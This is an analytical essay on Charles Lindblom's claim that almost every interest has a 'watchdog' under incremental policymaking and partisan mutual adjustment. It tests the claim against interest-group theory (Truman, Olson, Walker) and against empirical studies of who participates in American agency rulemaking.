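# The claim that every important interest has a watchdog in mutual adjustment

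## What Lindblom claimed and the theory behind it

The watchdog claim is an argument in the theory of public policy. It holds that in a society of many groups and agencies, somebody else will usually look after the interests that officials leave out when they make a decision. Charles E. Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, made the claim in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), a short article in Public Administration Review about how administrators choose policies. When the journal's editors introduced Bendor's *Incrementalism* (2015), they called Lindblom's article the most cited, reprinted and downloaded in the journal's history.

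Lindblom wrote as a pluralist. Pluralism is the view that policy results from competition and bargaining among many groups, none of them dominant on every issue. Pluralists had mostly valued this arrangement because it keeps power from collecting in one place. Lindblom thought it also led to better decisions, because many decision-makers, each looking after a few things, would often take better account of the whole range of a society's values than one body trying to weigh them all. Since this claim is comparative, finding an interest that nobody defends does not refute it unless a central body would have served that interest better.

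### Root and branch

Lindblom began with an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could start by ranking every relevant value by importance, such as full employment, a fair return for business, the safety of small savers, and the avoidance of a stock market crash. He would work out how much of each value is worth how much of every other. He would then list all the possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets to abolishing public controls, use economic theory to compare them, and pick the one that yields the most value overall. Lindblom called this the root method, because it goes back to fundamentals every time. Central decision is policymaking by one body that tries to weigh all the relevant values together in this way. Lindblom called the ideal behind it "synoptic".

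The other way, the branch method, is less ambitious and builds outward from existing policy. The administrator takes one fairly simple goal, such as keeping prices level, and lets a few others, such as full employment, complicate it. He disregards most other social values. He compares a handful of policies that differ little from the present one, picks one, and expects to correct it as results arrive. The general practice is now known as incrementalism.

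A University of Utah teaching page, *"Muddling Through"?*, reproduces the five-row table in which Lindblom compared the root and branch methods. In the root method, officials settle their values first and then look for means, and a good policy is the best means to the agreed end. In the branch method, they choose values and policies together, and the usual sign of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, even if they disagree about what it is for. According to the row on scope, which is the relevant one here, root analysis is comprehensive, while branch analysis neglects important outcomes, important alternatives and, most awkwardly, important values that the policy will affect.

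Lindblom argued that an administrator loses little by ignoring policies far from the present one, because they have little chance of adoption and their effects are hard to predict. He observed in the 1959 article that American parties agree on fundamentals and compete over small differences. Both favoured full employment, for example, but defined it somewhat differently. Government support for the unemployed became accepted policy through small shifts from the early 1930s to the Employment Act of 1946.

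Considering only modest changes does not excuse neglecting values, because an official could still ask how each change to a road programme would affect everybody. Lindblom's first answer was that no official could really do this. Two years later, in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) pointed out to economists who wanted more orderly public budgets that the federal budget ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings on it to many thousands more. No person or committee could make all the comparisons that a true overview requires. Dividing the work among subordinates helps, but somebody at the top still has to fit the pieces together, and subordinates acquire goals of their own and slant what they report upward. If important things will be left out anyway, even leaving them out at random might be better than trying and failing to include everything.

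That defence is weak, and Lindblom did not rely on it. His stronger answer was that the omissions need not be random, because one decision-maker will pick up what another leaves out.

### The passage of 1959

The watchdog passage takes up a few paragraphs of the 1959 article, and it contains four separate claims.

Lindblom supposed that every value neglected by one agency is a major concern of at least one other. The agencies would then have a helpful division of labour, and none would face a task beyond its capacities. In such a system, he wrote, "every important interest or value has its watchdog". A watchdog is a group, agency or person for whom a given interest is a main concern and who acts when something threatens it. It can repair damage that others have already done (redress) or foresee an injury and prevent it (anticipation).

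The system described so far is hypothetical, and Lindblom conceded that even this version has faults. One agency might destroy a value before another came to its defence, or despite the other's efforts. He replied that any form of organisation can lose important values, including one whose agencies try to consider more than is humanly possible. This is true, but it shows only that both systems can lose values. Ranking them would require knowing how often each does so, and which values it loses.

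Lindblom then claimed that the United States approximates this hypothetical system, because its citizens are free to combine in pursuit of almost any common interest and its government agencies are sensitive to pressure from the groups they form. He concluded, in the best-known sentence of the passage, "Almost every interest has its watchdog." This claim differs from the hypothetical in two ways. The hypothetical watchdogs were agencies with powers of their own, whereas many of the real ones are private groups that have to influence an agency, so protection depends on both the group and the agency. The hypothetical also covered every important interest, while the factual claim covers almost every interest, important or not. Free association and responsive agencies don't guarantee that the few interests without a watchdog will be trivial.

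Third, Lindblom added a disclaimer that he was not claiming every interest has a sufficiently powerful watchdog. He gave this only half a sentence, but it matters a good deal because an interest may have a devoted defender and still lose every time.

Lindblom's last claim is that mutual adjustment, for all its faults, can often secure "a more comprehensive regard for the values of the whole society" than any attempt to think everything through. The word "often" is part of the claim, which compares mutual adjustment with central analysis as real people would carry it out. The root method excludes nothing in principle but has to leave things out in practice. Lindblom argued that it does so by accident, whereas officials using the branch method exclude things deliberately and on grounds they can defend.

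This contrast is somewhat misleading. A highway department may deliberately leave church attendance to the churches, but nobody chooses which interests will end up with no defender anywhere. Those omissions are as accidental as any planner's, and they are the ones that count against the system as a whole.

Lindblom's example was income distribution. No part of the American government has an overall policy on it, but a policy emerges from the dealings of farm groups, labour unions, municipalities, school boards and tax authorities with the agencies responsible for housing, health, highways, national parks, fire and police. An income problem that one of them ignores becomes central for another. The example shows that a policy responsive to many interests can arise with nobody in charge of it. But Lindblom did not compare the result with what a central body would have produced, so the example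 gives the comparative claim little direct support.

Lindblom also argued that watchdogs work better when policy changes in small steps, because a group can then more easily predict what others will do next and repair any harm once it has happened. The argument would be much weaker without this condition. A group that could have coped with a slightly larger road budget may not know what to expect from a wholly new policy, or have any way to undo it. Narrow-mindedness becomes almost a virtue in this account, since people who care about one thing and know it well are less likely to neglect it. When several agencies each protect their own concerns, it is even more certain that one will attend to what another neglects.

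### How partisans adjust to one another

By 1961 Lindblom was calling the process that connects these decision-makers partisan mutual adjustment. They coordinate by adapting to one another as they pursue their own aims, without a central coordinator. They need not share values, cooperate, or even recognise that they have a problem in common. Lindblom differed on this last point from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher whose account of decentralised coordination he otherwise admired. Polanyi had in mind something like scientists who know they are working on pieces of one puzzle.

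Lindblom distinguished three forms of mutual adjustment. In atomistic adjustment, a decision-maker ignores the effects of his choices on others, as a firm does in a perfectly competitive market. For example, the promoters of a highway programme pay no attention to church groups, taxpayer associations or wildlife conservationists. Those groups then alter their own plans to suit their changed situation, which may in turn change the situation of others. The process could eventually settle down, though Lindblom did not insist that it would.

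In deferential adjustment, a decision-maker avoids any policy that would harm another group and looks for options among the rest. Some members of Congress drop an aim if it turns out to challenge the President's programme, and in certain areas the President gives way to a congressional coalition. They defer partly out of a settled respect for jurisdictions and partly out of fear of retaliation.

In strategic adjustment, decision-makers try to influence each other directly. They argue, as when a senator who wants lower taxes appeals to a free-spending colleague's own values. They bargain, as the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau did when they exchanged promises and produced the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River. Or they injure and obstruct one another, sometimes through an ally, as when a group gets the President to dismiss the head of an agency that stands in its way.

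These forms protect a bystander's interest in very different ways. Atomistic adjustment allows only redress, after the harm is done. Deference allows anticipation, since a watchdog may prevent an injury without doing anything, merely because others expect it to retaliate. But people defer most readily to those who can hurt them, so this mainly protects the strong. Strategic adjustment can provide redress or anticipation, provided that the watchdog has something to argue, trade or threaten with.

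What attracted Lindblom to the whole arrangement was how little it asks of anybody's mind. No one has to collect all the facts or agree on what society wants. Coordination arrives as a by-product, much as prices do in a market. He granted that decisions can interlock without forming any desirable pattern, and he answered with a set of hypotheses. The first is that partisan mutual adjustment allows "any value held to be important by any group of people" to become influential in policy-making. The common complaint that many interests have no part in a given decision misses the mark, he thought, since it is enough for each interest to have influence somewhere. (Other hypotheses hold that the process often gives conflicting values satisfactory weights, and that it secures the consent democracy needs.)

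This hypothesis is bolder than the 1959 sentence in one respect and more cautious in two. It is bolder because "almost every" has become "any". It is more cautious because Lindblom now said only that a value *can* gain influence, which is compatible with its never doing so, and because he now spoke of values that some group of people holds, whereas in 1959 he had not separated interests from values. People can have an interest in something that nobody yet values. For example, people who unknowingly drink from a contaminated well have a strong interest in having it closed, even if nobody yet regards closing it as important. The hypothesis covers such an interest only after somebody discovers it or takes it up on the drinkers' behalf.

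### The highway programme

Lindblom's most detailed example of watchdogs at work is an invented case in the 1961 paper. The President and some of his advisers agree to greatly expand highway spending to serve national defence, reduce congestion for civilian drivers, and promote economic development. They ignore nearly everything else the roads will affect. Lindblom listed the equal treatment of the fifty states, deaths in car accidents, the design of cars, the profits of existing toll roads, the destruction of homes and recreational areas, sales of cars and of home furnishings, the character of home life, and participation in organised religion.

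Then the programme goes to Congress. Some of the neglected interests, such as representatives of the states or the toll-road authorities, speak up at once or have already done so. They may quickly agree with the sponsors on changes to the programme, without either side having to adopt the other's values. Other groups come forward while Congress is considering the bill. Still others wait until the law has passed and then press the officials who carry it out.

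The churchmen come last. Years later, they notice that too many people are out driving on Sunday instead of attending services, and they look for ways to combat the trend. They may never connect it with the highway programme, but Lindblom argued that they do not need to, because they can work on attendance without knowing which decision reduced it. He added that people may not act to protect a neglected value until a decade has passed and the danger to it has become plain.

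Lindblom concluded that people commit a fallacy of composition when they reason that because each official ignores important values, policy as a whole ignores them too. If other decision-makers attend to the values one official neglects, the policies taken together can be rational even though no single decision is. The logic is correct. Lindblom said he meant the example to show only that such an outcome is possible, although he added that the processes in it are familiar.

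The churchmen do well because they belong to an organisation that existed before the roads did and counts attendance among its main concerns. The decline is gradual, and they can see it from the pulpit. Most importantly, it is reversible, since a family that went driving this Sunday can come to church next Sunday. Some other losses on Lindblom's list cannot be reversed. A safety group that forms ten years into the programme may prevent later deaths on the new roads, but it can do nothing for the people who have already died. A demolished neighbourhood does not come back when its former residents get a hearing. Redress for such losses is at best compensation, so only anticipating them protects what is at stake. Lindblom listed fatal accidents and furniture sales in the same sentence without distinguishing reversible losses from irreversible ones.

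The volume containing Lindblom's paper also printed comments by two economists. Abram Bergson of Harvard agreed that others may consider what one decision-maker neglects, but wondered whether an official who relied on this "might not often be disappointed". Gerhard Colm of the National Planning Association criticised the lack of any notion of a general interest, as distinct from the sum of partisan ones. He also asked how unborn generations could express their preferences about programmes that would affect them, which called into question whether mutual adjustment can work at all for people who are not there to take part in it. Neither economist offered evidence on how often it fails, and Lindblom had offered none on how often it succeeds.

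Lindblom thought policy should be judged by the process that produced it, so he did not think he had to support his claim with evidence about results. He argued that economists usually judge markets this way. They check whether competition was workable and, if it was, accept the outcome without checking whether each resource went to its best use. There is a good reason for this approach, since people who disagree about values will disagree about which results are good. But it depends entirely on being able to tell a sound process from an unsound one, and Lindblom acknowledged that, for lack of research, nobody could yet say when mutual adjustment is satisfactory and when it is not.

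### Forerunners

The idea that private interests can protect the public interest predates Lindblom. In *Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison proposed to make up for "the defect of better motives" by setting rival interests against each other, so that each office would check the others and every individual's private interest would be "a centinel over the public rights". David Truman later explained how new interest groups form. According to Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, Truman held in 1951 that when economic or political change disturbs the lives of people who share an interest, they become aware of what they share and, if they feel strongly enough, form an association, which may disturb others and lead them to organise too. Robert Dahl argued in 1956 that in the American system "any active and legitimate group" will very probably get an effective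 hearing at some point on the way to a decision (quoted in Krouse, 1982, *Polyarchy & Participation*). The words "active" and "legitimate" limit this claim considerably, since the same theory describes organised minorities bargaining amid an apathetic majority.

Lindblom's watchdogs look for oversights, while Madison's sentinels look for the abuse of power. Lindblom drew this distinction in a footnote to the 1961 paper, where he wrote that a political scientist asks whether these processes guard against too much concentrated power, but he was asking whether they help a society to choose rationally. He developed the idea in two books, *A Strategy of Decision* (1963) and *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, by Social Science Works, describes them as classics that people probably refer to more often than they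 read.

### The argument in steps, and what a watchdog needs

A watchdog differs from an elected representative, who answers to a constituency for everything at once. Elections carry little information about particular values. Lindblom noted that a voter may back the winning candidate while disliking his foreign policy, and that most of the choices governments face never come up in a campaign. A watchdog has a narrower job and doesn't need to be elected to do it, as with the churchmen who guard Sunday attendance. A legislator can be a watchdog, but only for interests that he makes a main concern, so people can have a representative without having a watchdog for each of their interests.

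A watchdog does not need a veto, which is the power to stop a decision alone. Lindblom's examples include the National Wildlife Association and the American Forestry Association, rivals that could not make laws or administrative decisions by themselves and so sought allies among legislators, other groups and voters. Conversely, someone with the power to block a measure may not care about the interest it threatens.

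With that settled, the argument of 1959 and 1961 runs as follows.

1. No official or committee can take account of every value that a complex decision affects, and those who try will leave some out anyway.
2. An official may therefore attend to a few values and neglect the rest, so long as each neglected value is a main concern of somebody else.
3. Where people can organise freely and agencies respond to organised groups, almost every interest is a main concern of somebody.
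4. These watchdogs protect their interests by redress and by anticipation, and mutual adjustment carries the effects into policy without a coordinator.
5. Policy moves in small steps, so watchdogs can usually see what is coming and repair what has gone wrong.
6. Policies made in this way, taken together, therefore often show regard for more of a society's values than a central decision would.

The claim about human limits is hard to dispute, and few would deny that it is acceptable to neglect interests that others really are looking after. The argument is most likely to fail in its factual claims about who organises, what their efforts achieve and how fast policy moves. Even if all of those are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it also requires an estimate of how badly central decision-making performs. Human limits are a reason to expect central decision-making to fall short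 of its ideal, but they do not show how far short it falls.

Lindblom left the conditions of a sound process to later research, but his own wording implies most of them. First, a watchdog must exist, which the claim about free association is meant to secure. Second, it must notice the threat. To seek redress, it need only notice the damage, as the churchmen did, but to anticipate harm, it must see the connection between a proposal and its own concern before anything has happened. Third, it needs a way to reach the decision or a later decision that could undo the harm, which is why Lindblom made so much of agencies that are sensitive to pressure. Fourth, it must have enough weight to change the result, which he expressly declined to promise. Fifth, it must act before the decision takes effect if it is to prevent harm, or before the damage becomes permanent if it is to obtain redress. Lindblom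 admitted two failures in 1959, and they correspond to the last two conditions. A value lost before its defender could be roused is a failure of time, and a value lost despite its defender's efforts is a failure of weight.

A watchdog must meet all five conditions to protect an interest, which is harder than it may look. If, to use invented numbers, a watchdog had a 90% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others, it would meet all five only about 59% of the time. Lindblom would presumably reply that many interests have more than one watchdog, and a second would help. Two such watchdogs, failing independently, would protect the interest about 83% of the time. But the second adds nothing if both read the same reports and miss the same danger.

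The same list applies to a central body, but its weak spots are different. It is assumed to exist, it has access to the decision because it makes the decision, and it would normally have the power to protect any interest it chose. Lindblom's main objection is that it can fail to notice a problem, because it has too much to look at and no member whose main concern is the thing about to go wrong.

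## Whether every interest gets an organised defender

Lindblom thought watchdogs would exist because Americans are free to form groups and government agencies listen to those groups. But people who are free to form a group often don't, and political scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about how much this matters.

### Truman's potential groups

David Truman's theory that interests organise when they are disturbed is the best argument on Lindblom's side. If it is right, an interest with no organised group is usually one that nobody has yet harmed, so it probably has little need for a watchdog.

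Truman also thought that people could have influence before they organised. He called those who share an interest but have not formed an association a "potential group" (later writers often say "latent group"). Officials know that such people may organise if provoked, so they try not to provoke them. This anticipation protects the group without its having to hold a meeting or hire a lobbyist. For example, a mayor knows that he must not let the taps run dry, even if no association of tap-water drinkers has told him so.

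The mayor's case is an easy one, though, because everyone would notice dry taps within the hour and blame him. He has much less to fear from people who unknowingly drink from a contaminated well. The threat of future organisation protects people best when they would recognise the harm and know who caused it.

Truman himself dropped the idea in 1959, the year of Lindblom's article. Walker (1966), in *A Critique of the Elitist Theory of Democracy*, treated it as a variation on the older doctrine that a normally passive public would rise up against leaders who violated basic democratic values. Truman looked instead to the leaders of parties, unions and trade associations to defend those values. He was worried about demagogues rather than routine decisions such as road budgets, so his change of mind doesn't refute Lindblom. Still, if unorganised citizens can't be relied on to defend the basic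 rules of democracy, it is hard to see why officials would fear their reaction to an emissions standard.

### Olson's objection

The economist Mancur Olson challenged the basic premise of Truman's account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who would all gain from a campaign may each have good reason not to contribute to it.

In an invented example, a proposed rule would cut solvent fumes from furniture factories, and a million people live close enough to benefit. The cleaner air would be worth $20 to each of them, or $20 million in total, and a campaign for the rule would cost $2 million. Gifts of $50 from 40,000 neighbours would cover that, but each giver would lose $30 even if her gift alone decided the outcome, because the rule is worth only $20 to her. Asking all million neighbours for $2 each hardly helps. If their gifts together took the campaign from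 no chance of success to certainty, each gift would on average raise the chance by one in a million, which is worth a five-hundredth of a cent to the giver. She would also get the same cleaner air if the others paid and she gave nothing.

Suppose the rule would cost five manufacturers $3 million each. Any one of them would gain by paying for a $1 million opposing campaign alone, provided the campaign had better than a one-in-three chance of working. Only the manufacturers campaign, even though they have $15 million at stake and the neighbours have $20 million.

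This reasoning applies to people who count only their own gains. A neighbour who cared about everybody's air as much as her own would see that each $2 gift brings about $20 of benefit on average, and she might well give. Olson's argument therefore allows for people to organise around causes that attract the generous, but it undermines Truman's expectation that a shared injury will normally be enough to make them organise.

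Olson allowed that large groups sometimes form, either because they offer members something that outsiders can't get or because they can compel people to join. Walker gave the example of two linked American associations for retired people, whose combined membership grew from about 750,000 in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. People joined for the medical insurance, tours and discounts, and the associations became an important voice on policy for the elderly. Unions relied on closed shops to compel workers to join, and some small firms feel they have to join a trade association because it writes the technical codes for their products.

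A watchdog can thus arise as a by-product of an insurance scheme. This is lucky for retired people, who are a large market for insurance, but it gives no reason to expect a watchdog for every threatened interest.

### Patrons and entrepreneurs

The kind of group that Olson thought hardest to organise multiplied in the years around his book. Walker surveyed national membership groups concerned with federal policy in 1980 and 1981 and received usable answers from 564 of the 913 he approached. Half of the citizen groups, meaning those open to anyone regardless of occupation, had begun since 1960. In that period they multiplied at twice the rate of groups based on an occupation. (The survey could reach only groups that were still alive, and citizen groups probably die younger, so Walker was careful not to treat this as conclusive.)

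Olson's own explanations did not fit these newcomers. Only about 15% of the citizen groups offered insurance, and insurance commissions and direct services brought in about 1% of their revenue. Walker found that they had overcome the problem by raising money from people and institutions outside their membership. Outside money had helped start 89% of the citizen groups, compared with 34% of the groups drawn from profit-making occupations. Many still depended on it in 1980, when citizen groups got less than half their income from dues, publications and conferences, compared with 89% for the profit-sector groups. Private individuals were much more willing than foundations or government agencies to be the sole backer of an untried group.

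Robert Salisbury had offered a related answer in *An Exchange Theory of Interest Groups* (1969). He compared the founder of a group to the founder of a business. The organiser puts up the initial capital and offers benefits to members, who may value good company or the chance to support a cause as much as any material service. In return the organiser gets a position and perhaps a living. This explains how a group can form even though no ordinary member would have started it. But an organiser still needs capital and people who will pay for the benefits, so an interest whose holders are poor or hard to find is less likely to attract one.

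Both replies show that Olson's problem has solutions, but under these solutions almost every interest will have a watchdog, as Lindblom claims, only if almost every interest appeals to somebody with money to spend. Patrons choose which groups to fund. Walker found that 46% of the groups receiving government money wanted more government intervention in society, compared with 21% of those receiving none, and he took this as a sign that agencies mostly fund groups that share their politics. Patrons can also withdraw their funding. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical campus organisation of the 1960s, had over 20,000 paying members at its height, but its main income came from the United Auto Workers. When the union stopped its grants, the organisation's staff and central office collapsed almost at once.

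A further difficulty is that many groups formed only after the government had acted on their interests. More than half of the 46 groups for the elderly in Walker's survey started after 1965, the year Congress created Medicare and passed the Older Americans Act. Groups in education, mass transport and environmental protection also formed after major laws in their fields. These groups could defend the new programmes against cuts, but they couldn't have first brought the interests to the government's attention. Somebody inside or close to government had already done that. Lindblom could accept this, since he counted agencies and legislators among his watchdogs, but it means free association deserves less credit than he gave it.

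### Legislators who think ahead

A legislator may protect people who have neither a group nor a patron, because he is afraid of how they will vote at the next election. *Legislators and Interest Groups* (Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger, 1986) models this formally. In the model, interest groups offer legislators campaign resources in exchange for help with policy, and legislators use the resources to win votes. If voters in a district dislike what a group wants, their representative will lose votes by helping it and will want more in return. The group does better to approach a legislator whose voters don't care or don't know about the issue. Unorganised voters therefore have some influence over their own representative without having to lobby him. The weakness of this protection is that the furniture manufacturers in the earlier example can take their request to a legislator with no furniture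 factories in his district.

Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) revives something close to Truman's potential groups. In Arnold's account, legislators consider the opinions that inattentive voters might form later if a challenger or a journalist drew their attention to the matter. But voters can punish a legislator only if they feel an effect, connect it with a government action, and see that the legislator contributed to that action. A tax increase easily meets these conditions, but a slightly higher rate of cancer around a factory, twenty years after a vote on a technical amendment, almost certainly does not.

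The argument also applies only to people who vote or who can influence those who do. In a passage that Walker quotes, Robert Dahl claimed that most citizens have a moderate degree of indirect influence because elected officials keep citizens' "real or imagined preferences" constantly in mind, but he made an exception for non-voters who have no influential contact with voters.

There is some evidence on whether legislators act unprompted. According to *Policy Influence*, a study of pressure campaigns aimed at American agencies, members of Congress are more likely to involve themselves in the making of a regulation when advocacy groups have mobilised the public. That supports the idea that legislators respond to voters who might turn on them. It also suggests that somebody usually has to do the rousing, in which case anticipation by legislators is partly a service that organised groups provide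 and can't fully replace them. (Groups may also choose issues that legislators already care about, which would produce the same pattern.)

### Who has an organisation

Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady made the broadest attempt to find out which interests are represented in Washington. For *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012), they classified the organisations listed in directories of national politics by the people or institutions each represented. Business predominated. Few organisations represented the poor, and hardly any were made up of poor people themselves. Walker's survey gave a similar result. Nearly 80% of his groups recruited mainly from a particular profession or industry, even though he had left out companies and unions.

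Counting organisations doesn't measure how much each one does, and a single energetic group might be enough for Lindblom. But a count can also overstate how well an interest is defended. In *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), Dara Strolovitch surveyed national organisations that represent women, racial minorities and people on low incomes, and found that they were less active on issues affecting their worst-off members than on issues affecting better-off ones. A women's organisation might work harder on affirmative action in universities, for example, than on welfare, although welfare matters far more to poor women. Poor women would be counted as having a watchdog, but under the definition used here they have one only if their particular interest is among the organisation's main concerns.

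### Who takes part in rulemaking

Much of the best evidence on which interests go unrepresented comes from rulemaking, the process by which American agencies write binding regulations. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. The process is formally open to every interest, and the published comments let researchers see which ones took part.

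Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limited emissions from one kind of industry, such as boat manufacturing or coke ovens. The people who breathe the air are close to Olson's textbook case of a group that is hard to organise, because they are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware that a rule is coming. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups commented on 48%. The average rule drew 35 comments from industry and 2.4 from public interest groups. This contrasts with the legal scholar Steven Croley's 2008 claim that "regulatory decisionmaking is seldom done in the dark anymore".

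The gap was far wider before the EPA published its proposals. Wagner and colleagues counted an average of 84 informal contacts per rule between the agency and industry, by letter, telephone or meeting, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. The EPA did not have to log these contacts, so the count is incomplete, but former employees suggested that the logs did not favour one kind of group over another. The agency has a reason to settle the main questions at this stage, because a later change that goes well beyond the published proposal may force it to start the comment process again.

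News coverage of the rules in the same study casts doubt on the hope that legislators will anticipate trouble, because voters will not punish anybody for a rule they never hear about, such as a standard on boat factories. Over 19 years, major newspapers ran 32 articles about individual rules in the set. These covered only 12 of the 90 rules, and most appeared after the comment period had closed.

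People who breathed the pollution had some defenders even in the half of these cases where they seemed to have none. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues thought that public interest groups had brought most or all of the lawsuits behind those deadlines. The groups seem to have spent their limited money where it achieved the most. A deadline suit is cheap and nearly always succeeds, and even a weak rule was an improvement, since large plants had emitted toxic pollutants with hardly any control before 1990. State governments commented on 72 of the rules. In a sample of 35, those that took a clear position mostly asked for more protection, although some asked for less. Lindblom's watchdogs could be agencies as well as private groups, so the states and the EPA both count.

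The groups made sure that rules appeared on time but had much less to do with the middle of the process, when the content was decided. Wagner and colleagues suspected that the deadlines may even have made matters worse by leaving a hurried agency more dependent on industry for technical information. A central body would be just as dependent, because firms know the most about their own emissions. The groups could win their suits so easily only because Congress had already set a timetable in law. Their most effective tool therefore came from a broad decision to regulate a whole class of pollutants, which is not the sort of small step that Lindblom had in mind.

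Recent work suggests that air pollution is not a special case. Jim Rossi and Kevin Stack concluded in *Representative Rulemaking* (2023) that industry dominates most rulemakings and that many involve no citizens or public interest groups. For *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on the rules that implemented the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, both within and across types of organisation. For-profit banks took part more than credit unions did. Organisations also took part more if they spent more on campaigns and on lobbying Congress.

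In financial regulation, advantages seem to accumulate, with the organisations that are strong in one arena also appearing in the next. This seems to count against the early pluralists' belief, as described in Manley's *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), that political inequality was "noncumulative", meaning that people who lacked one resource would usually have another. By that reasoning, a group too poor to lobby Congress might make up for it by sending a good letter to an agency.

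Having an organisation does not guarantee equal access either. When the Federal Reserve was setting limits on debit card fees, small banks were exempt but feared that the limits would become the norm for everybody. Their active trade association asked for a separate schedule of rates. According to Carpenter and colleagues, officials met individually with several large banks but no small banks while developing the rule. In *Who Gets a Seat at the Table?*, Guseva, Hutton and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in 453 rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 1995 and 2024. Ordinary investors sent most of the comments, generally short ones, while institutions sent detailed comments and met officials.

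Sometimes agencies issue rules without letting anyone comment. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six American science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration and found that the agencies had issued 182 of them without a comment period. Minovi wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes many of the administration's policies. American law lets agencies skip this step for good cause, and they have long done so for many minor rules, so the number doesn't show how much access shrank. Still, the formal right to comment, on which much of this evidence depends, is a policy that governments can change.

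One result is more encouraging for Lindblom. *DOCKET* (2026), which used a language model to sort public comments on American rules, found that different kinds of participant attend to different things. Industry devoted 63% of its attention to economic concerns, and law firms devoted 67% of theirs to legal and constitutional ones. Labour unions devoted 39% to safety, more than other participants did. This is very close to the division of labour Lindblom described, but the coverage is thin, as half of the provisions that drew any comment drew no more than two.

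In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) extracted 12,243 proposed obligations, such as deadlines and monitoring requirements, from EPA rules and matched public comments to them. Only 212 obligations drew any opposition, and only 312 drew any support. These figures are too low, because more than half of the comments sent to the EPA consist only of an attachment, and the study could include just a small sample of those. Even so, commenters seem not to address large parts of a rule. Organisations and individuals also tended to comment in different rulemakings, so they often could not check each other.

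Fan and Yao found no comment on most of the obligations that the EPA revised. Private contacts or unread attachments may explain some of these changes. Officials may have made others after spotting a problem themselves, in which case the interest had a defender inside the agency whom the public record does not name.

### Counting the absent

Some kinds of interest seem to go without a defender more often than others. They include interests spread over many people who each have little at stake, unless they find a patron or become a popular cause, as clean air has. People with little money are at a disadvantage even when their stake is large, and so are the worst-off members of groups whose leaders have other priorities. People who would benefit from a rule are probably less visible than those who would bear its costs. *The New Era of Tech-Enabled Traceability* (Kwon et al., 2026) raised this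 concern about the 1,198 comments on an American record-keeping rule for tracing food through the supply chain, since people who will avoid food poisoning because of the rule have no way of knowing it.

Whether Lindblom was right that "almost every" interest has a watchdog depends on how finely one divides interests, so this evidence doesn't settle the question. Clean air in the United States plainly has several watchdogs, some of them large. But if the interest is narrowed to clean air for people living around boat factories, it is possible that no public interest group commented on the rule that mattered to them. The more finely interests are divided, the more of them lack a defender, and Lindblom never said how finely he meant to divide them.

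Silence is also hard to interpret. When nobody speaks for the neighbours of a factory, they may be satisfied with the proposal, trust the agency, not know about the proposal, or be unable to afford a lawyer. If Truman was right, officials may have taken care not to provoke them, but the record would look the same if officials had ignored them completely. Even the participants are hard to count. *Lawyers as Lobbyists* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2024) describes how exceptions in the disclosure rules let many powerful advocates present their lobbying of agencies as legal work, which keeps it out of the official reports. Fan and Yao had to infer from the titles of comments whether an organisation or an individual had sent them. One method put the organisations' share at 29% and a stricter one at 14%.

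A fair test would list every interest that a decision affects and then check whether anyone defends each one. Researchers can come close to this for banks, because regulators know every bank and a study can compare those that commented with those that did not. Nobody keeps such a list of interests in general, and a researcher who drew one up would be most likely to miss the interests that nobody has yet spoken for.

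## Whether the defenders carry enough weight

A group can organise, notice a threat, get a hearing and still lose. Lindblom knew this, and in 1959 he declined to claim that every watchdog is powerful enough. Two years later he explained why he thought unequal power damaged his argument less than it might seem to.

### Weights without a formula

Suppose a new road would save commuters ten minutes a day but destroy forty homes. People disagree about how much the minutes should count against the homes. If the commuters and homeowners bargain, any compromise they reach implies a rate of exchange between the two. Lindblom argued in 1961 that society has no agreed formula for such questions, so a planner who assigns the weights is being arbitrary too. Many different systems of weights are equally satisfactory by any standard that people agree on. Lindblom therefore thought he had to show only that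 the weights from bargaining are sometimes better than a planner's.

He expected the weights to be satisfactory fairly often, because policy would respond more to values that many people share or hold intensely. Groups with similar interests form alliances, which helps the widely shared values. Even a small active minority could produce acceptable weights, as long as its values, and how strongly it holds them, roughly match those of all the citizens who are not indifferent.

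The claim that bargaining is "sometimes better" than planning is too weak for an official who wants to ignore the forty homes, because the official needs to know that bargaining will usually protect them. And if no standard can rank two systems of weights, as the argument assumes, bargaining can't be better than planning even sometimes. Lindblom must have had a rough standard in mind, because in the same paper he wrote of gross disparities in influence that go beyond a defensible weighting "by any ordinary estimate". People who can't agree on what ten minutes are worth may still agree that the homes should count for something.

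### The price of consent

Lindblom defended even some of the gross disparities. Democracy works only if its main groups accept the rules, and he suggested that a society secures this acceptance by conceding to each group whatever it demands in return. If too many groups demand too much, democratic government becomes impossible. Under mutual adjustment, everyone can see when a group is frustrated enough to withdraw its consent, and the others can decide to give it what it wants. A seemingly unfair share of influence may therefore be a concession that preserves the constitution. He wrote that we may regret such concessions, but we should be clear about what we are complaining of.

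He admitted that groups can abuse this arrangement and that it sometimes turns into "blackmail, as perhaps it has been in the fight against desegregation". In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court had ruled that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Two years later, 101 southern members of Congress signed a manifesto against the ruling. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 rather than integrate them.

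Lindblom mentioned the case in only half a sentence, but it damages the claim much more than he allowed. He says that a society gives something up to win a group's consent, without saying who in the society loses it. White southerners set the terms for their consent, northern politicians accepted them, and Black southerners, who had no part in the deal, suffered the consequences.

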